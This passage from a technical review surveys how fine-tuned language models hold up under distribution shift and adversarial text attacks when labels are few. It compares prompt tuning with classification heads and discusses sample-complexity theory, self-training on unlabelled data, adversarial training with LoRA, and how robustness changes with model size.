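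Those last results overstate how well the models do, because Mosbach and colleagues kept the version of each model that did best on HANS. When they chose versions by accuracy on the training task instead, only the largest models did well on HANS with 16 examples, though more examples still helped. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 50 labelled examples from the shifted data were enough to tell which versions did well on HANS.

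They also compared the prompt with a new random head using 16 RTE examples, and the prompt did better overall on both RTE and HANS. The few-shot advantage is therefore not limited to BERT-sized models, but this comparison covers only one task and one training size and does not control for clean accuracy.

Tests of natural shift become harder to trust as models grow, because a large model's pretraining data may include the test data. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by using artificial languages with invented grammars, which also make it possible to measure exactly how far the test data are from the training data. Fine-tuning and in-context learning performed about equally well under shift, and both did well only on the language closest to the one learned.

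Another way to avoid shortcuts is to train a classifier to model what the inputs in each class look like. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) takes this approach and reports higher accuracy both with and without shift. A prompt-tuned model, like one with a classification head, instead learns to pick the label from the text, so it can rely on any feature that predicts the label, including shortcuts. Generative classifiers still take a lot of compute to run and are largely untried on language tasks.

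### Question answering and the shape of the curve

The best evidence for question answering, which Liu and colleagues left out of their prompt comparison, comes from Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022, *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*). They took more than 350 models adapted to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested them on 15 other datasets. In this task, the head marks where the answer begins and ends in the passage, while a prompt-tuned model writes the answer out.

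At the same SQuAD score, few-shot models with a prompt were more robust than fully trained models, while few-shot models with a head were about as robust. As the GPT-type models were given more training examples, from 16 up to 1,024, their SQuAD scores improved and their effective robustness fell. Liu and colleagues also saw the advantage fade, but the two studies disagree about untrained prompts. Awadalla and colleagues found these more robust than any fully fine-tuned model with the same SQuAD score.

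How much of the advantage remains after training on all of SQuAD is less clear. Awadalla and colleagues write in one place that tuning with a prompt is more robust than tuning with a head, and in another that only the few-shot prompt-tuned models depart from the common line. Their most robust few-shot models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo, are also the largest they tested in that setting, each with more than a billion parameters, so size or design may account for part of the advantage.

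All these comparisons assume that shifted accuracy follows some regular curve as clean accuracy rises. Yuan and colleagues examined that curve on 20 datasets from five tasks, mostly with T5 models that they tuned with templates, and found several shapes:

- On sentiment and most tests of toxic comments, shifted accuracy rises in a straight line with clean accuracy, but more slowly.
- On question answering, it rises slowly up to a turning point and then quickly.
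- On inference, it mostly falls first and then rises, in a V shape.

The V matters most for few-shot work. On its left side, weaker models do better on shifted data because they haven't yet learned the shortcut. In Utama and colleagues' experiment, HANS scores also fall as MNLI scores rise. A straight baseline through such data could make a few-shot model appear to have robustness that it would lose with more labels. Liu and colleagues' interpolation handles this better because it doesn't fit a single line to the points.

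### Why attacks give a different answer

The prompt's advantage does not fade in the same way under attack. In Liu and colleagues' sentiment tests with BERT-base, the advantage is gone after about 130 examples, but Raman and colleagues' prompt-tuned BERT-base still leads by 6.3 points under TextFooler after training on all of SST-2. Both studies use the same pretrained model and include SST-2 as a training set, so neither the model nor that dataset can explain the difference.

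One reason may be that a shifted test set measures average accuracy, while an attack searches for inputs the model gets wrong. Two models with the same average accuracy can differ widely in how often attacks on them succeed.

Adversarial training also affects the two kinds of robustness differently. Yuan and colleagues tried one version, FreeLB, on all their tasks. It added 6.1 points on AdvCivil, a set of toxic comments they had made with automated attacks. Its average gain on the other 14 shifted test sets works out to about half a point. AdvCivil was also the only test set where models with higher clean accuracy consistently did worse, probably because the attacks removed the cues those models had learned to use.

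Li and colleagues found a similar split in fine-tuned image classifiers. Accuracy on images from other domains was similar across fine-tuning methods, except for plain linear probing, which was worst at 61%, compared with 73% for full fine-tuning. They suggest that accuracy under attack depends on low-level features that fine-tuning easily damages, while accuracy under natural shift depends on broader features that fine-tuning damages less.

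The difference between Liu and colleagues' results and Raman and colleagues' could still come partly from MVP's averaging, which may help with any number of labels. Running TextFooler on Liu and colleagues' models at every training size would separate the two explanations. If the prompt's lead under attack also disappeared at around 130 reviews, averaging or the training settings would more likely explain the lasting lead in the MVP study.

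## Does robust accuracy need more data, and what can replace labels?

Clean accuracy often improves before robust accuracy does, as it did when Nookala and colleagues trained LM-BFF on growing samples of film reviews. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that a gap like this is sometimes unavoidable. In the task they describe, a simple method can learn from one labelled example, but no method can learn robustly without many more. Later work showed that most of the extra examples don't need labels.

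### One example for clean accuracy

The task has two classes, +1 and −1, and each input is a list of d numbers. An input from class y is the mean of its class plus random noise:

x = yθ + σ · noise

Here θ is a fixed list of d numbers that the learner doesn't know. Its Euclidean length is √d, so its entries are typically about 1 in size. The noise added to each entry has standard deviation σ, which grows in proportion to the fourth root of d. When d is large, the noise in any single entry is far larger than the signal, so a classifier has to combine many entries to recognise the class.

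The simplest learner multiplies one labelled example by its label and uses the result, w = yx, as its weights. It classifies a new input x′ by the sign of the score w · x′. For a new input from class +1, the score is d on average, because θ · θ = d. The noise in the two inputs adds a random error of about σ²√d. Since σ² grows in proportion to √d, this error is a fixed fraction of the average score, and the fraction is small if σ is small enough. One labelled example then gives at least 99% clean accuracy, however large d is.

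An attacker may shift every number in the input by up to ε. The most damaging shift moves each number against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Weights from a single example are mostly noise, so that sum is about 0.8σd. The attack therefore makes a score of d negative when 0.8εσ exceeds 1. Because σ grows with d, this happens for any fixed ε once d is large enough.

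If the learner averages n labelled examples, the noise in its weights shrinks by a factor of √n, and the attack fails roughly when

n > 0.64 · ε²σ²

The number of examples needed therefore grows with σ², which means with √d. Schmidt and colleagues prove the same growth rate rigorously.

Suppose, for illustration, that d is one million, σ is 10 and ε is 0.2. One example gives an average score of 1,000,000 with a typical error of 100,000, so the clean prediction is almost never wrong. The attack lowers the score by about 1,600,000, so it almost always succeeds. Four labelled examples bring the robust error below 1%. If d rises to 100 million and σ to 31.6, one example is still enough for clean accuracy, but robust accuracy takes about 30. A shift of 0.2 can matter despite noise of 10 because most of the noise cancels out, while the attacker's shifts all push the score in the same direction.

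### Why no method can do much better

A cleverer learner might need fewer examples than simple averaging. Schmidt and colleagues rule out a large saving. They let each entry of θ come from a standard normal distribution and show that every learning method has a robust error of at least ½(1 − 1/d), which is practically a coin flip, if

n ≤ c · ε²√d / log d

for some constant c. After n examples, the best available estimate of each entry of θ is typically only √(n / (σ² + n)) in size. When n is small, every one of the d estimates is below ε, and the attacker can subtract the whole estimate from the input. The learner then has no information left that separates the two classes. The logarithm appears because the attacker has to cover the largest of the d estimates, which is somewhat larger than a typical one.

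The attacker in this proof uses one shift per class and doesn't query the model. The need for more data therefore doesn't come from attacks that adapt to a particular classifier, and it could also arise with a fixed set of altered inputs.

Whether robust accuracy needs more data depends on the kind of data. In a second task from the same study, every number in the input is either +1 or −1. Rounding each number to the nearer of the two undoes any shift smaller than 1, so one example is enough for both clean and robust accuracy. A spelling corrector that restored every misspelled word would do the same for a text classifier under a misspelling attack.

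Schmidt and colleagues also trained image classifiers on attacked images, using training sets of different sizes. On SVHN, a large set of photographed house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. On CIFAR-10, the classifier resisted attacks on nearly all its training images but on only 47% of the test images, so its resistance did not generalize well to new images.

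### What pretraining changes

The theorem fits fine-tuning poorly in two ways. Text attacks replace or misspell a few words, whereas the theorem's attacker shifts every number in the input slightly. The theorem also assumes that the learner starts with no information about θ, while pretraining already gives a model a great deal of information about language.

The same arithmetic can estimate how much prior knowledge could help. Suppose pretraining has narrowed θ to combinations of k known directions out of d. The learner can then discard the noise in the other directions, so it needs only about k/d times as many examples. In the case with 100 million numbers, if k were 1% of d, the learner would need one example instead of about 30. This extension is a rough calculation, not one of the published theorems. Real pretraining may also give a model features that are useful but easy to attack.

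The lower bound applies to all learning methods, so it can't explain why a prompt would beat a classification head when both start from the same pretrained network. A randomly initialized head could still leave a model further from that bound, for instance by distorting pretrained features.

### Unlabelled data

A classifier can fail under attack because it was already wrong about the original input or because the attacker changed its answer. This gives an upper bound that Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) use in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*:

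robust error ≤ clean error + share of inputs whose prediction the attacker can change

Only the first term depends on the correct labels. Reducing the second requires the model to give the same answer to an input and its altered versions, which it can learn to do from unlabelled text or images.

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, turn this into a method called robust self-training:

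1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled examples.
2. Use it to label a large unlabelled collection.
3. Train a second classifier on both sets, with a loss that penalises any change of prediction under attack.

They prove that self-training can achieve robust accuracy in Schmidt and colleagues' task with only as many labels as clean accuracy requires, and the rest of the data can be unlabelled. Uesato and colleagues prove a similar result with a single labelled example and a number of unlabelled ones proportional to ε²√d. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) also reaches this conclusion for a mixture of Gaussian distributions.

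Wrong guesses in the second step do little harm. If 80% of the guessed labels are right, the signal in the average is (0.8 − 0.2)θ, or 0.6θ. This has the same direction as θ, and only the direction matters for the prediction. More unlabelled inputs then average away the noise. Carmon and colleagues' guarantee for unlabelled inputs requires 72 times as many inputs as their guarantee for labelled ones, but the true ratio may be much smaller because neither constant has to be tight.

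Irrelevant data increase the required sample size more sharply. If only half of the unlabelled collection belongs to the task and the rest is pure noise, the learner needs twice as many relevant inputs, so the collection must be four times as large.

Uesato and colleagues tested the idea on images by hiding most of the labels in two standard datasets. The table gives percentage accuracy under attack.

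| Dataset | Labelled images only | With unlabelled images added | With true labels for all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | 32.5 | 54.1 | 55.5 |
| SVHN, 1,000 labels | 66.0 | 84.4 | 86.2 |

By these figures, the unlabelled images gave 94% and 91% of the improvement that labelled ones would have given, slightly less than the "over 95%" that Uesato and colleagues report. Carmon and colleagues got a similar result on SVHN with 73,000 labelled and 531,000 unlabelled images. The unlabelled images raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points, and training with their true labels added at most one more point.

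Neural networks need the penalty in the third step. When Carmon and colleagues trained the second CIFAR-10 classifier in the ordinary way on the same extra images, its accuracy was 96.4% on unaltered images and zero under attack. With the penalty, its accuracy was 89.7% on unaltered images and 62.5% under attack. iPET trains in the ordinary way on its guessed labels, so unlabelled text alone is less likely to explain its good results on AdvGLUE.

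These methods should suit someone with a few dozen labelled reviews and thousands of unlabelled ones. Self-training needs a first classifier with reasonable clean accuracy, and a prompt could help produce one. In Raman and colleagues' experiment, only the prompt-tuned model reached that accuracy with 60 news items. The three studies of unlabelled data used images, and none tested this combination.

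### Adversarial training with few labels

Adversarial training can also make more of the labels a researcher already has. Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, combine it with parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which freezes most or all of the pretrained network and trains only a small number of weights. They use four such methods:

- LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix and trains only those two. With their setting for the DeBERTa model, this replaces the 589,824 trainable weights of a 768 × 768 matrix with 6,144.
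- QLoRA does the same but stores the frozen weights at lower precision to save memory.
- Adapters are small trainable layers inserted into the network.
- BitFit trains only the bias terms, the constants that layers add to their outputs.

After three ordinary passes through the data, every update works as follows:

1. Convert the text to a list of numbers, e, and calculate the ordinary loss.
2. Calculate the gradient g, which shows how the loss would change with each number in e.
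3. Shift every number by ε = 0.0001 in the direction that raises the loss: e′ = e + ε · sign(g).
4. Calculate the loss on e′ and use it to update the trainable weights.

The shift raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. The same kind of sum makes the attack in Schmidt and colleagues' task so effective. The effects of random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out. For a message of 12 tokens with 768 numbers each, random shifts would typically change the loss about a hundredth as much if all the gradients were equal in size. The extra calculations make each LoRA update take about 1.4 times as long.

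Cohen and colleagues tested this on a small subset of Banking77, in which a model sorts bank customers' messages into 77 kinds of request. The table shows how many percentage points adversarial training added to DeBERTa-v3's accuracy on clean messages and on messages with random word changes.

| Method | Clean | Words replaced | Words deleted | Words swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 23.6 | 18.8 | 18.7 | 17.1 |
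| BitFit | 16.0 | 11.2 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| Adapters | 13.3 | 9.4 | 9.8 | 6.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Every method improved accuracy more on clean messages than on noisy ones, so the gap between clean and noisy accuracy widened, by about 5 to 6.5 points with LoRA. This is mainly an improvement in sample efficiency, because the models learned the task better from the same labels, and most of that improvement carried over to noisy messages. The published gains don't include the starting accuracies, so they can't show whether effective robustness also improved.

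Results with BERT-base on clean messages fit this reading. The gains are smaller than with DeBERTa and shrink as the training set grows.

| Share of the training data | LoRA | LoRA with adversarial training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36.3 | 43.3 | 7.0 |
| 10% | 66.4 | 72.9 | 6.4 |
| 20% | 82.5 | 84.8 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 89.1 | 89.9 | 0.9 |
| 100% | 91.6 | 91.8 | 0.2 |

The 10% sample has about 1,000 messages, or 13 per class. By interpolation, plain LoRA would need roughly 1,300 to 1,400 messages to reach 72.9%, so adversarial training reaches that accuracy with 300 to 400 fewer labels. On long film reviews, which have two classes, the gain was only 0.6 points even with 5% of the data.

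The method also depends on a good choice of ε. With 1,000 messages and ε = 0.0001, accuracy was 72.9%. It fell to 67.4%, close to plain LoRA, when ε was ten times smaller, and to 63.0%, worse than plain LoRA, when ε was ten times larger. Someone with a few dozen labelled messages would struggle to find the right value.

### Does full fine-tuning benefit less?

Cohen and colleagues suggest that adversarial training helps the parameter-efficient methods more because these methods adjust fewer weights, while full fine-tuning is more likely to overfit the shifted examples. A simpler explanation is that full fine-tuning had already learned the task better and had less room to improve. The accuracies before adversarial training would help decide between these explanations, but the comparison with full fine-tuning includes only the gains.

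In Raman and colleagues' experiment on BoolQ, adversarial training improved full fine-tuning by about ten points under a real attack. That experiment used far more data and a search for damaging words, so it doesn't contradict the gain of about one point on Banking77, but it does show that such a small gain isn't typical of full fine-tuning in general.

Parameter-efficient tuning may also be more robust than full fine-tuning, even without adversarial training. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2025 master's thesis by Ajinkya More at Purdue University, which found that methods such as LoRA withstand noise and attacks better than full fine-tuning. One possible explanation is that freezing the pretrained weights protects useful features. On small samples, however, the methods need to be compared at equal clean accuracy. When trained on 5% of Banking77, BERT-base with LoRA classifies only 36.3% of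 clean messages correctly, so it can't get many noisy ones right either.

### Training on altered text

Small shifts in a model's internal representation of a text don't cover every change to the text itself. Deleting a letter from "card" splits one familiar token into two rare ones, which moves the representation much further than ε. For such changes, Cohen and colleagues generate every version of a text that one kind of single-character edit can produce, use the gradient to estimate which version would raise the loss most, and train on it.

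They tested this on BLESS, a task in which a model identifies how two words are related, using DeBERTa-v3 with LoRA and 1,000 training examples. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Clean | Letter deleted | Letters swapped | Letter doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.8 | 60.7 | 56.8 | 68.5 |
| Small internal shifts | 89.8 | 60.8 | 57.2 | 68.7 |
| Shifts and character edits | 89.6 | 65.1 | 62.8 | 72.5 |

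Clean accuracy is practically the same in all three rows, so the gains of 4 to 6 points in the last row are effective robustness. They may not extend to other kinds of noise, because training used the same kinds of edit as the test. The small shifts alone made no clear difference here, probably because ordinary training had already brought the model close to 90%.

For tasks where the model writes out an answer, Cohen and colleagues had a larger language model, GPT-5.2, write several altered versions of each training text, then trained at each step on the version with the highest loss. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3.2-1B with LoRA on 200 SQuAD questions. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 58.9% to 59.8% on clean questions, from 32.4% to 35.1% with swapped words, and from 47.3% to 52.2% when words were replaced by others that sound alike. Accuracy rose more under noise than on clean text,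 which is closer to effective robustness than the Banking77 result. But this table has no measure of variation between runs, and the smaller gain under noise could easily be due to chance.

With Qwen-2.5-7B, the same approach added 14.8 points on clean questions and about 21 points on two kinds of character noise. The clean gain is suspiciously large, because the 7B model scored slightly lower than the 1B LLaMA before this training. An exact match requires the right wording as well as the right answer, so part of the gain may come from Qwen learning the expected format.

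In practice, the altered texts in this method substitute for labels. Five versions of each of 200 labelled questions provide 1,000 additional training texts, which need no new labels because the answer stays the same. A fair control would train on a randomly chosen version from the same set, to separate the benefit of extra text from the benefit of picking the hardest version.

The content of the altered texts probably matters too. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained reward models, which score a chatbot's answers to help it learn. An attack succeeds if edits to a bad answer make it score higher than a good one. For a three-billion-parameter model, simple character and word edits succeeded 93.3% of the time. Training the model to give paraphrases similar scores barely changed this (92.7%), but training on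 the edits lowered it to 67.0%. Accuracy on unaltered answers changed by no more than about half a point in both cases.

Cohen and colleagues use random noise in all these tests, with no attacker looking for the most damaging change. Their results therefore measure average accuracy on noisy text and may be weak evidence of robustness to TextFooler. Tamber and colleagues show how much the strength of an attacker's search can matter. With a limited search, edits fooled an ordinary search-ranking model 72% of the time and an adversarially trained one only 9%. A more thorough search fooled them 99.7% and 78% of the time. The adversarially trained model was still more robust, but the limited search had greatly overstated its robustness.

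### How much altered data is enough?

Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, varied the amount of altered training text for models that write code. Their standard training set has 30,087 pairs of instructions and solutions. They altered the wording of 60% of the instructions, for example with typos or synonyms, and trained on sets from a quarter to three times the standard size (about 7,500 to 90,000 pairs).

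For four of the six models, doubling the standard set reduced the relative drop in performance on altered instructions by 25 to 35% and left clean performance about the same. Tripling it mostly gave no further benefit. With a quarter or half of the standard set, clean performance fell and the relative drop grew. The larger sets probably contain several altered versions of the same instructions, because there are only 30,087 original pairs. If so, the experiment shows that rewording the same tasks has a limited benefit, and 90,000 distinct tasks might have given a different result.

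Ordinary fine-tuning provided most of the robustness. The table shows the average percentage of programs that passed their tests for the standard training set.

| Training | Clean instructions | Altered instructions | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1 | 6.2 | 19.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30.9 | 26.3 | 4.6 |
| Fine-tuning on altered instructions | 29.9 | 26.8 | 3.1 |

Fine-tuning on unaltered text raised performance on altered instructions by 20 points. Using altered text instead raised it by only another half a point and lowered performance on clean instructions by one point. The smaller gap in the last row comes mostly from this loss in clean performance. The average relative drop fell from 12.8% to 8.2%, which makes the improvement look clearer than it is. The test has 161 programming problems, so half a point is less than one problem.

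Without fine-tuning, five of the six models solved only 3 to 5% of the altered problems, although they solved 14 to 29% of the clean ones. These uniformly low scores suggest that the alterations disrupted something basic about how the models process the task. Any fine-tuning on instructions could repair that, so the large first step probably reflects something other than resistance to noise.

### Larger models

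Larger models learn from fewer adversarial examples, but size alone doesn't make them robust. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, fine-tuned classifiers with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters on 20,000 labelled examples per task. Their attacks search for a short string that changes the prediction when added to the text. On film reviews, the success rate fell from almost 100% against the smallest Pythia model to under 20% against the largest. On spam detection, however, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Among the newer Qwen2.5 models, size and robustness were even less consistently related.

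They then added adversarial training in rounds. In each round, they attacked the current model to create 200 altered examples, added these to a growing pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the original data. On several tasks, five rounds lowered the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. The five rounds created 1,000 altered examples in total, all from text that already had labels.

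Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but more total computation, because each round takes more computation with a larger network. Much of their lead existed before adversarial training, since the training helped large and small models by about the same proportion. At every model size, an attacker could offset a doubling of the defender's computation by less than doubling their own.

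Larger models were better at resisting strings placed slightly away from where they had appeared in training, but no model reliably resisted strings at the start of the text. Adversarial training can therefore replace some labels only if the researcher can roughly predict the attack.

Even within a model family, models with more parameters can be easier to attack. Tamber and colleagues tested three published reward models trained on 26 million comparisons between answers. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

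| Parameters | Simple edits | Edits guided by the model's gradients | Plausible word replacements | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 86.0 | 86.3 | 95.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 billion | 57.3 | 68.3 | 89.7 | 0.6 |
| 8 billion | 84.0 | 88.0 | 93.7 | 2.0 |

The mid-sized model was the hardest to fool with edits, and the largest was the easiest to fool with inserted sentences. The two larger models differed by almost 27 points on simple edits, too much to be sampling error on 300 answers. But there is only one model of each size, so a chance difference in training could explain why the mid-sized one did best.

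These studies don't show whether a prompt still has an advantage in larger models. Howe and colleagues put a new classification head on every classifier, and Tamber and colleagues gave the reward models they trained a new output layer. Neither study compares this with a prompt, and neither do Cohen and colleagues or Liu, Foundjem and colleagues. The closest evidence comes from Sood and Savelka, who compared heads with prompts on Qwen3 but only for clean accuracy, and from Yang and colleagues, who compared OPT models under attack with and without a head, but not at equal clean accuracy.
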